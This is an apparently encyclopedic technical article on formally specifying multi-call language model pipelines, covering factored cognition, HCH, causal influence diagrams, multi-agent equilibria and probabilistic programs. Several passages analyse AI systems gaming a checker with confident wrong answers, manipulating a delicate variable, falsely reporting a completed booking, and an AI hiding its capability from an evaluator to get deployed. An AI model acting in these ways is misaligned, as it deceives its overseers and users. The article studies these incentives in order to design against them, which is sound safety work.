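# Formal specification languages for language model pipelines and agents

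## What a multi-call language model system is, and why one would specify it formally

Many AI systems are *pipelines*, ordinary programs that call a language model several times, pass text from one call to the next and use tools such as web search. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a small one that finds out which placebo a medical trial used. The first call picks the most relevant section of the trial's paper, and the second extracts the placebo from that section. A formal specification language is a notation with a defined meaning for stating precisely what such a program is or what it must do. Engineers have used these languages on conventional software for decades. Pipelines are harder to specify because the language model can return different text on every run, and because much of what matters about a run depends on what that text means.

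### Calls, tools and scaffolds

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an output, the system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

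*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) uses this factorisation to treat the model as a stochastic policy, a rule that maps everything so far to a distribution over the next action. Each model call draws one text from a distribution. The temperature controls how widely the draws spread, and at temperature zero the call becomes, in principle, an ordinary function of its prompt. Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026) point out in *PPDL* that uncertainty compounds along a pipeline run because the prompts contain earlier draws.

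A call also has no memory. According to Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the surrounding code has to package the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions again at each turn. This code is the *scaffold*, which many developers call a harness. It builds prompts, runs tools and decides what happens next. A tool is a function that the scaffold can run, such as a search or a shell command. The model only produces text. When the text has the form of a tool call, the scaffold runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt.

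The thing to specify is thus never the model alone. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes the behaviour of the whole as a combination of two policies,

$$\pi_{\text{overall}} = f(\pi_{\text{LLM}}, \pi_{\text{scaffold}}),$$

and places the tools outside both, in the environment. The split has a practical use: if every configuration faces the same tools, a difference in behaviour must come from the model or from the scaffold.

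In many pipelines the programmer fixes the order of the calls in advance. An *agent* is a scaffold in which the model chooses the next action, in a loop, until it stops or reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction and uses "workflow" only for systems with predefined code paths. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), which concerns agents that translate mathematics into the proof language Lean, sets out the agent loop in thirteen lines. The history starts with the instructions and the task. At each step the scaffold sends the history to the model and appends the reply. If the reply calls a tool, the scaffold runs it and appends the result; if the reply indicates success, the loop ends. After $T_{\max}$ steps the loop ends in failure. The code limits the number of steps but does not fix which tools run or in what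 order.

A run's *trace* is the ordered record of its prompts, outputs and tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, a booking agent can end a run by reporting that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A specification over traces can catch that false report only if the trace includes an event from the database.

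### Factored cognition and HCH

*Factored cognition* means answering a hard question by splitting it into many small, mostly independent questions and combining the answers. The research organisation Ought built a project around the idea. Its *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment about the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person may then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies who are equally capable, also have 15 minutes each, and run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, and then gives every copy 100 copies of its own. Ought wanted to put thinking into a form that a machine learning system could be trained on. If people record their deliberation as small, explicit steps, a model can learn to imitate those steps.

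Ought first described the project publicly in May 2018. Its early prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, supported splitting questions recursively, and in January 2020 Ought reported on experiments in evaluating arguments about film reviews step by step. By September 2022 the work had moved to programs that call language models. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, a tutorial from that month, uses "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), released at the same time, records the inputs and outputs of each function in such a program. In the placebo example, a developer can use this record to see whether the first call returned the wrong section or the second misread the right one.

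The system's designer chooses how much context to include with each subquestion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes having a model write subquestions and answers in one continuous output from "factored decomposition", where the model receives each subquestion in a new context. The new context gives the model less opportunity to use spurious information from the original question without saying so.

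The idealised form of factored cognition is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted the idea in January 2016. A man named Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Write $H(q, M)$ for Hugh's answer to question $q$ when he may consult machine $M$. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

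$$M(q) = H(q, M) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

An equation like this need not have a unique solution. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it reads $M(q) = M(q)$, and every machine satisfies it. Readers of the post raised the problem, and Christiano agreed that unless the chain of queries ends, many solutions fit the definition and someone has to rule out the bad ones. One repair, raised in the same discussion, is for Hugh to consult the machine only on questions smaller than the one he was given. Another is a depth limit. Let $M_0$ be Hugh working alone, and let $M_{n+1}(q) = H(q, M_n)$. Ought's one-step amplification corresponds to $M_1$ with at most 100 consultations, and under the same limit $M_2$ needs up to 10,101 workers (1 + 100 + 10,000). Christiano also defined a version that could be built, in which a prediction algorithm replaces the human at every level. These definitions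 don't guarantee that enough small steps add up to a good answer, which remains a hypothesis about such systems.

### The example pipeline

A small factored pipeline will serve as the common example for every notation. It takes a question $q$ from a user and makes model calls in four roles: splitter, answerer, combiner and checker. In plain pseudocode:

```
for attempt = 1, 2, 3:
    s1, s2  = splitter(q)
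    a1      = answerer(s1)
    a2      = answerer(s2)
    a       = combiner(q, s1, a1, s2, a2)
    verdict = checker(q, a)
    if verdict = pass:
        send(a)
        stop
stop without sending
```

The splitter writes two subquestions. Each goes to a separate answerer, whose prompt doesn't contain the other subquestion, its answer or the original question. The combiner reads the original question, both subquestions and both answers, then writes a final answer. The checker reads the original question and the final answer and returns pass or fail. If the answer passes, the scaffold gives it unchanged to the send tool, which delivers it to the user. If it fails, the process repeats from the splitter, and the new prompts include nothing from the failed attempt. After a third fail, the run ends and the user receives nothing.

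Each attempt makes five model calls: one splitter, two answerers, one combiner and one checker. A run has one to three attempts, so it makes five, ten or fifteen model calls. Sending is a tool call, so it isn't included in these totals, and only the scaffold can trigger it. The pseudocode assumes that the splitter's text divides cleanly into two subquestions and that the checker replies with one of two words, but real model output sometimes violates these assumptions.

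Both halves of the design are common in practice. Anthropic's guide to building agents describes running independent subtasks in parallel and using one call to evaluate another's output in a loop. In that loop, the evaluator's feedback goes back to the writer, but here the scaffold discards it to keep the attempts separate. The dedicated send tool follows advice in Anthropic's harness guide. A rule about sending needs an identifiable send event, which a dedicated tool provides as a named action with typed arguments that the scaffold can intercept or log. A general shell tool gives the scaffold only a command string, whatever the action.

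### Specification, semantics, safety and liveness

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system is or must do, in a language with defined meaning. The pseudocode above describes what the example system is, and "The user never receives an answer that the checker has not passed" states something it must do. The *semantics* of a language assigns each expression a meaning, which for pipelines is usually the set of runs that the expression allows. Under the obvious semantics, the pseudocode allows a trace with a send after the second check but not a trace with two sends.

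Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, argues that popular frameworks let developers configure agents in files whose meaning nobody has formally defined, and that this causes several problems. An agent without a tool for finishing may loop indefinitely, and no existing development tool warns about it. Developers cannot establish whether two configurations that look different do the same thing. They also split one agent into several by trial and error, because they cannot show that the new version behaves like the old.

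The two basic kinds of requirement on runs are *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Their practical difference is the evidence needed to show a violation, as Tripakis (2019) explains in the lecture slides *Formal Specification*. A finite trace is enough to show that a run violates a safety property. For example, once a system has sent an unchecked answer, no later event can correct the violation. Showing a liveness violation takes an infinite trace, because a system that has not yet responded might still respond at the next step. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds cover all requirements on single runs.

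In the example, "the scaffold never makes a sixteenth model call" is a safety property, and "every run eventually ends" is a liveness property. The three-attempt limit caps a run at fifteen calls, so the run must end if every call returns. Liu proves a general theorem of this form for loops with a step limit, also assuming that every model call and tool call terminates. "The user eventually receives an answer" is also a liveness property, but the example lacks it because three fails in a row end the run without an answer.

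### Three reasons to write one

People want formal descriptions of pipelines for different purposes that are easy to confuse, and a description that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

*Incentive analysis* identifies what the trained parts of a system would benefit from influencing. Suppose developers train the combiner and reward it whenever the checker returns pass. The combiner then benefits from any wording that makes a pass more likely, whether or not the answer is right. Reppert and colleagues describe the general worry that when developers train a model on feedback about outcomes, the model may benefit from misleading its users wherever that feedback is biased or incomplete. An analyst can look for such an incentive before the system runs, but needs to know which part is rewarded for what, and the pseudocode doesn't include this information.

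*Testing* measures how often the system fails on a sample of runs. Because outputs vary, one run per task provides little evidence, and Anthropic's evaluation guide describes two measures for repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With independent trials that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, pass@3 is about 98 per cent and pass^3 about 42 per cent. The example pipeline, with its three attempts, achieves the higher figure only if its checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sampling can also miss rare failures. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent.

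*Verification* requires a proof about all runs. A verification method is *sound* if every system it approves has the property on every run that the semantics allows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes the guarantee for methods that check a fixed workflow before it runs: if the workflow passes, none of its traces can violate the property. In the example, one can prove that only passed answers reach the user without knowing anything about the model, because the send instruction runs only if the verdict is a pass, even if every call returns gibberish. Proving that only *correct* answers reach the user would require a premise about the checker, which is itself a model call and can be wrong. Mandel and colleagues avoid calling components that score or filter outputs "verifiers" because, they say, the word misleadingly implies soundness.

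Soundness is also relative to the property as written. Dantas and colleagues stress that a checker working from a mistaken formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. A check can also reject a good result. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

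### Four kinds of description

A *causal influence diagram* represents the pipeline as a decision problem, using a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the rewards that the analyst assumes it maximises. A *probabilistic program* defines a probability distribution over results by sampling a random value for each model call and weighting its runs. A *typed prompt program* declares the input and output types of each call, and a checker enforces them. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), even code that the model writes during a run must pass the type checker before it executes. Descriptions by *permitted event sequences* define which traces are acceptable. They can be written in a temporal logic, whose formulas specify what must hold before, after or until other events, or drawn as a message sequence chart, which shows the messages each agent sends and who receives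 them.

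## Pipelines as decision problems: causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows who makes the decisions in the example pipeline, what information each decider has and what each stands to gain, none of which is in the pseudocode.

The best reason to describe a pipeline as a causal influence diagram is that training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour no developer has thought of. A list of known faults can't cover such behaviour, but developers know the rewards and the flow of information before training starts. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that this knowledge is often enough to rule out an incentive, even when nobody knows how strongly one variable affects another. This suits pipelines because nobody can write down the function by which a checker model turns an answer into a verdict, but the scaffold's code shows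 that the checker's prompt contains only the question and the final answer. Getting the arrows right is usually the hard part of causal modelling, but in a pipeline most of them follow from the code.

The method assumes that each trained model acts as if it maximised its reward. This assumption is disputable. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues defend it in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) as a way of predicting behaviour, because a model that receives no reward after training may still act as if it did. Recent evidence is mixed. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Malenfant had models choose between keeping a private payoff and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Malenfant varied the price and the share of the team's reward that went to the deciding model. For each price, there is a share at which a payoff maximiser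 should start to pay. Across nine prices, GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted share on average, and two other models switched within 0.03. Another two paid more than half the time at every setting. One of them, Fable 5, paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where paying left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. The payoffs were assigned in a game, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards in training.

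### The diagram and the model behind it

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles. *Decision nodes* represent an agent's choices, *utility nodes* represent its rewards, and *structure nodes* represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, so the agent can base the decision on the variable at the arrow's tail. All other arrows represent causal influence, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

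Suppose that developers train only the combiner and reward it whenever the checker returns pass. For one attempt, the diagram is:

```
structure nodes:    q, s1, s2, a1, a2, verdict
decision node:      a   (the combiner's answer)
utility node:       u   (1 if verdict = pass, otherwise 0)

information links:  q, s1, s2, a1, a2 -> a
causal arrows:      q -> s1         q, s1 -> s2
                    s1 -> a1        s2 -> a2
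                    q, a -> verdict
                    verdict -> u
```

An arrow runs from `s1` to `s2` because the splitter writes `s2` after `s1` in the same output. The splitter, the answerers and the checker are also models, but their outputs are structure nodes here because the analysis holds their behaviour fixed. A whole run would need three copies of this graph, and any copies after a pass would be idle.

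A *structural causal influence model* adds the numbers that the graph leaves out. It is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives every variable its own source of noise. $F$ contains a function for each variable except the decision, which computes the variable's value from its parents in the graph and its noise. $P$ is a probability distribution under which the noise sources are independent. For the verdict, the function has the form

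$$\text{verdict} = f(q, a, \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ covers the randomness in the checker's sampling. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy $\pi$ for choosing on the basis of what it observes. An optimal policy maximises the expected total utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$. Every possible checker gives a different model, but all of them fit the same graph, and the graphical tests make claims about all of them at once.

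These claims fail if the graph is wrong. This matters for methods such as the one in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), where a language model agent draws a graph of its own task and revises it as it works. The theorems then apply to the model's graph, which may omit an arrow that exists in the real system.

### Three incentives and their tests

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could expect more utility by observing it before deciding. The test for this uses *d-separation*, a rule for reading from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain ($X \to W \to Y$) or is a common cause ($X \leftarrow W \to Y$). A common effect ($X \to W \leftarrow Y$) blocks the path unless the agent knows it or something downstream of it. A variable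 can have value of information only if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, an unblocked path connects it to a utility that the decision affects.

In the example, the question `q` meets this condition through the path from `q` to the verdict to `u`. The subquestions and subanswers don't, because `q` or `a` blocks every path from them to the reward. An optimal combiner could therefore ignore both subanswers without losing any reward, even though the pipeline exists to produce them. This follows because the diagram assumes an ideal decider. The verdict depends only on the question and the answer, and an ideal combiner could work out the best answer from the question alone. A real combiner can't, which is why designers split questions. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that problems of bounded rationality don't show up prominently in this kind of analysis, which is a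 serious gap for factored cognition. If the answerers and the checker can all search the web, the facts they find are a common cause of the subanswers and the verdict, so the subanswers may be valuable even to an ideal combiner.

A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The test is to delete the information links from observations that can't be valuable, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In the example, only the link from `q` remains, so if an overseer corrects a mistake in the first subanswer by hand before the combiner runs, at least one optimal policy ignores the correction. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, point out the same risk for corrective instructions from a human overseer in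 general.

A variable can have a response incentive even when observing it has no value. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school, where race affects which school a student attends. Once the predictor has the school, race adds no useful information. The graph still allows a response incentive on race, because a change in race would change the school and therefore the prediction. Withholding the school from the predictor removes that incentive.

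The concept that matters most for safety is the *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has on a variable $X$ if it can change its utility by influencing $X$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

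$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{observations}].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain an instrumental control incentive on $X$ with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the first copy makes a difference to its utility. The graphical test is whether there is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the example, there is a path from `a` through the verdict to `u`, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the verdict.

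A missing path is much stronger evidence than a present one. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then no decision changes $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, then changes in $X$ don't affect the agent's utility. Either way the two expectations are equal, so the incentive is absent from *every* model that fits the graph. When both paths are present, the theorem guarantees only that *some* model that fits the graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model, which also shows that no test using only the graph could do better.

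Three hypothetical checkers show how much the graph leaves unspecified. Suppose the combiner can give either a correct answer in plain words or a wrong answer that sounds confident.

| Checker | Passes the right answer | Passes the wrong answer | Combiner's best choice | Incentive to influence the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | either | no |
| Discerning | 95% | 20% | right answer | yes |
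| Easily impressed | 70% | 90% | wrong answer | yes |

The graph is the same in all three cases. With the discerning checker, the incentive is what the developers want, because it trains the combiner to give right answers. The test therefore identifies where to look for trouble, but the analyst still has to measure how the checker behaves. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Grading the answerers separately

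Now suppose that developers train the first answerer and grade it only against a reference answer `r1` for its own subquestion. The diagram for this decision is:

```
decision node:      a1
utility node:       u1   (1 if a1 matches r1, otherwise 0)

information link:   s1 -> a1
causal arrows:      q -> s1         q, s1 -> s2      s2 -> a2
                    s1 -> r1        a1, r1 -> u1
                    q, s1, s2, a1, a2 -> a
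                    q, a -> verdict
```

The only directed path from `a1` to `u1` is the direct arrow. The final answer and the verdict are downstream of `a1`, but no directed path leads from either to `u1`. The answerer therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the final answer or the verdict in any model that fits this graph, however capable the answerer is. Testing could not establish this, because a test covers only the checkers and questions that the testers tried. The answerer still affects the verdict, but it can't raise its reward by doing so.

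Small changes to training bring the path back. If developers give the answerers a bonus whenever the final answer passes, an arrow runs from the verdict to `u1`. A subtler change is to have annotators write the reference by editing the answerer's draft. The draft then influences the reference, and the answerer may gain by writing drafts that annotators will leave alone. The 2019 paper discusses an extreme case, in which a system predicts stock prices and developers grade it against the actual price. If traders trust the system, predicting that a company's shares will be worthless in a week can bankrupt the company and earn full reward. One remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, whose reward depends on how accurate the prediction would have been if nobody had read it. The actual price then has no path to the reward.

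### Cutting a path with the objective

A reward sometimes has to depend on something that developers don't want a model to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm. A user's political beliefs might be an example. The paper's method changes the quantity that training maximises, but not the environment.

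A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that travel along approved paths. The designer first chooses a default action $\bar{a}$ and works out $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the value that the delicate variable $Z$ would have had under the default. The score for an actual action $a$ is then

$$U_{Z_{\bar{a}},\, a},$$

the utility of $a$ with $Z$ held at that value. Because $Z_{\bar{a}}$ doesn't depend on $a$, the agent can't improve its score by changing $Z$.

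In one experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. For the path-specific version, the designers compute the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason, so it responds to the delicate variable, the person's position, without having an incentive to change it.

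Applying this to the combiner takes some care. Every effect of its answer on its reward goes through the verdict, so cutting that path would leave nothing to train on. The designer has to draw the graph more finely. An answer consists of claims and wording, and both affect the verdict:

```
a -> claims  -> verdict
a -> wording -> verdict
```

If wording is the delicate variable, the score becomes the verdict the checker would give the same claims in a default wording. In practice, a fixed rewriting step could put every answer into the same plain style before the checker grades it in training. That would remove the incentive to raise the score through tone, provided the rewriting removes the tone. It would not address false claims that seem plausible to the checker, because these affect the score through the path the designer kept.

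The first general difficulty is estimation. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so a designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The combiner's case is easier because the developers can run the checker on the rewritten answer. The second difficulty is that a model can do harm without an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender system in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only where the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem.

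### Debate, amplification and AI services

The 2019 DeepMind paper used these diagrams to compare proposals for building safe AI. Three of the proposals closely resemble pipelines.

In *debate*, two systems propose answers to a question and argue about them, and the system that convinces the user gets the reward. The diagram has a node for each statement, the user's judgement and each system's reward. Every route from a statement to a reward passes through the judgement, so each debater is in the combiner's position and may gain from anything that sways the user. The diagram also shows one advantage of debate, which is that the reward arrives before anyone acts on the advice, so a debater can't raise it by steering later events. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will expose misleading arguments, but this depends on how the user reacts to statements, which the graph can't express.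 The paper notes that the winning answer may be wrong.

*Supervised iterated amplification* trains factored cognition into a model. A user has existing systems answer the subquestions of a hard question and combines the results into an approximate answer $\hat{A}$. Developers then train a more powerful system to answer the hard question directly, with $\hat{A}$ as the target, and can repeat the process with the new system answering the simpler questions. This has the same structure as an answerer with its own reference. As long as the user produces $\hat{A}$ without reading the new system's answer, that system has no incentive to influence the user. The diagram also shows that the reward measures agreement with $\hat{A}$, not correctness, so a mistake in combining the subanswers enters the training target and then the next round.

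*Comprehensive AI Services* is Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services, such as one that models the world and another that plans. In the diagram, each service has its own decision and reward, and the output of one can be the input of another. An analyst can follow the arrows to see whether any service's output affects its own reward through another service. But the diagram has no utility node for the whole collection, and according to the paper, the overall system isn't naturally described in terms of agents. The same is true of the example pipeline, which can still give bad answers when the diagram shows that no single call has a bad incentive.

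Drawing these diagrams involves choosing which systems to treat as agents and which variables to merge or split. For amplification, the analysts treated the earlier systems as part of the environment because they found that making each one an agent complicated the diagram without adding much insight. Merging variables can hide a path that appears when they are split, as it does when claims are separated from wording.

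### Several agents and equilibrium

When developers train more than one part of a pipeline, holding the other parts fixed may give the wrong result. A *multi-agent influence diagram* assigns each decision and each utility to a particular agent. Unlike an ordinary influence diagram, it also represents an adversary's behaviour as a strategic decision (*Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, 2025). There is then no single optimal policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Analysts instead look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest.

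For a small example, suppose the combiner gets 1 for a pass and pays 0.2 for working carefully. Careful work always produces a right answer and careless work a wrong one. The checker gets 1 for a correct verdict and pays 0.1 for reading closely. Close reading always reveals whether an answer is right, and without it the checker passes everything. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the combiner is always careful, the checker does better by not reading closely, and then the combiner does better by being careless. In the only equilibrium, each mixes its choices so that the other has no reason to change:

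$$\underbrace{1 - 0.2}_{\text{careful}} = \underbrace{1 - r}_{\text{careless}}, \qquad \underbrace{1 - 0.1}_{\text{close reading}} = \underbrace{1 - p}_{\text{no close reading}}.$$

Here the checker reads closely with probability $r = 0.2$ and the combiner is careless with probability $p = 0.1$, so a wrong answer passes in 8 per cent of attempts (0.1 × 0.8). Halving the penalty for close reading halves $p$ but leaves $r$ unchanged, so an analysis of the checker alone would not show the effect.

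Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) normally assume that all agents know which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a human evaluates whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The capability is high with probability 0.1, and the human can observe it directly. The human gains 1 from deploying an honest system and loses 5 from deploying a dishonest one. The system gains 1 if the human deploys it and loses 1 otherwise. It mistakenly believes that the human can't see its capability and wants to deploy only weak systems.

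Their formalism represents this with a set of *subjective* diagrams. Each combines a diagram of the game with a probability distribution for each agent over the diagrams in the set. Because the diagrams refer to one another, a finite set can capture beliefs about beliefs to any depth. The example needs only two diagrams. The human is certain of the true diagram and knows that the system is certain of the other one. The system believes that the human shares its view.

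A Nash equilibrium exists if everything is finite and agents remember what they have seen and done, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that this solution concept is too permissive. The human gives zero probability to the game the system imagines, so a best response for the human can include any behaviour in that game, even random behaviour. The system would then have to expect the human to act irrationally. Their alternative, the *recursive best response*, cuts the hierarchy off at a finite depth. At the deepest level, the other agents' policies are given. The method computes a best response to them, substitutes it one level up and repeats. In the example, the system always reports low capability. The human anticipates this and deploys only when the report is true. In the one case in ten where capability is high, the system hides it and is not deployed. A similar mismatch could arise in a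 pipeline if developers train the combiner against one checker and deploy it with another.

### What is known for several decisions

The tests in *Agent Incentives* cover one agent that makes one decision. To extend them, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest either holding every decision but one fixed, as in the combiner's diagram, or treating an agent's whole policy as a single decision. The second option suits a pipeline in which one model plays all four roles and developers reward it for passes, but the analyst can no longer tell which call an incentive belongs to.

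Holding the other decisions fixed can give false reassurance. In *actor-critic* learning, an actor chooses actions that a critic scores highly, and developers reward the critic for predicting the real reward. The actor behaves as if it wanted to control the environment to get more reward, but the single-decision test finds no such incentive because the actor's own utility is only the critic's score. The finding of no incentive for the answerer has the same weakness. Suppose the reference answers come from another model that developers trained to pass the checker. An answerer that learns to match those references also learns whatever helps answers pass, even though no path runs from the verdict to its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study.

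For one agent with several decisions, the best results concern value of information. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved that a known test is complete for *soluble* graphs. A graph is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose each decision rule optimally without knowing the earlier rules. The test repeatedly deletes information links that can't carry useful information, because each deletion may make another link useless. If a link from a structure node survives, it is valuable in at least one model that fits the graph. The proof doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions, and they left control and response incentives to future work.

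This result generally does not apply to factored pipelines. If the splitter, the answerers and the combiner are modeled as one agent that developers reward for passes, the graph is insoluble. An answerer sees its subquestion but not the original question, so its best reply depends on how the splitter encodes questions. The splitter's best encoding depends on how the answerers will read it, so neither rule can be chosen before the other. This happens because the pipeline withholds context from the answerers, which is a defining feature of factored cognition.

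Carey, Lee and Evans study a minimal case of this kind, in which one decision observes a coin flip and a later decision observes only the earlier one. The agent scores 1 if the later decision matches the coin. It can always succeed if the later decision observes the earlier one, but succeeds only half the time otherwise, so that observation is valuable. Carey and colleagues proved that one condition in the leading test for insoluble graphs is necessary, but as of 2024 it was still an open question whether the test as a whole is complete.

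*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) makes the diagrams easier to assemble by defining models with open inputs, which are variables for which the modeller supplies neither a distribution nor a function. An analyst could model an answerer this way, with its subquestion as the open input, and could then connect it to other components. When the components form a sequence, solving the last one first can reduce the computation needed for the whole problem. The framework so far covers only a single agent.

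Even where the theory is complete, calculating *how much* information could be worth may be impractical. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest factor by which extra information could multiply a decider's payoff, over all non-negative payoffs. For a decider that forgets nothing, determining whether perfect information could multiply the payoff by at least a given factor is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The corresponding question about restoring forgotten information is even harder, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A designer who withholds the original question from the answerers could use this measure to bound the resulting loss under any non-negative reward, but the calculation may be infeasible for a large pipeline.

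## Pipelines as probability distributions: probabilistic programs

A causal influence diagram covers every checker that fits its graph, so it can't show how often a wrong answer reaches the user. Calculating that rate requires probabilities. Because each model call is a random draw, a program that makes several calls defines a distribution over whole traces. This distribution determines the program's failure rate, expected number of calls and chance of ending without an answer.

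This view requires few assumptions about the system. The analyst doesn't have to assume that a model maximises a reward or understands its prompt. Programs can include loops and branches because traces can have different lengths. The view also gives a common description of techniques that developers usually program by hand. Retrying until an answer passes a checker, taking a majority vote and ranking answers by a judge's score all reshape or approximate a distribution. A developer can therefore write the pipeline once and leave the choice of technique to separate software.

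### Strings as random variables

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu et al., 2022) proposed treating compositions of model calls as probabilistic programs. Existing probabilistic languages worked mostly with numbers, and the paper extended them to random variables whose values are strings. Each model call samples one of these variables, given the strings in its prompt. Calls to tools such as a calculator or a web browser go directly into the program.

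Their first example is *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out some reasoning before it answers. If $Q$ is the question, $T$ the thought and $A$ the answer, then

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(A \mid Q, T)\, p(T \mid Q).$$

The probability of an answer is a sum over every thought that could have led to it. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible strings, so practical methods approximate it. One method uses only one likely thought. Another, called self-consistency, samples several thoughts and takes the most common answer.

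In the example pipeline, the subquestions and subanswers are the hidden thoughts. For one attempt,

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2} p(s_1, s_2 \mid q)\; p(a_1 \mid s_1)\; p(a_2 \mid s_2)\; p(a \mid q, s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2).$$

The term $p(a_1 \mid s_1)$ doesn't mention $q$, because the first answerer never sees the original question.

A verifier, in this framework, adds a variable $V$ that equals 1 if the reasoning and answer are valid. To use the verifier is to *condition* on $V = 1$, which means keeping only the runs in which the verifier returns "correct" and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The checker in the example pipeline does the same thing. The answers that the scaffold sends follow the distribution

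$$p(a \mid q, \text{pass}) = \frac{p(a \mid q)\; p(\text{pass} \mid q, a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid q)\; p(\text{pass} \mid q, a')}.$$

The retry loop samples from this distribution. It draws a candidate, discards it if it fails the condition, and draws again, a method statisticians call *rejection sampling*. Because a new attempt includes nothing from the failed one, a sent answer has the same distribution whichever attempt produced it.

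Dohan and colleagues also tried only rejection sampling. They had a 137-billion-parameter model play both sides of Twenty Questions and sampled 50 conversations for each concept. The model solved 29 per cent of the tasks. They said the core technical challenge was efficient inference, which means finding good runs without sampling enormous numbers of bad ones.

### A case with numbers

Suppose that for one question the combiner writes the right answer with probability 0.3 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.7. The checker passes the right answer with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The share of right answers among those that pass is

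$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

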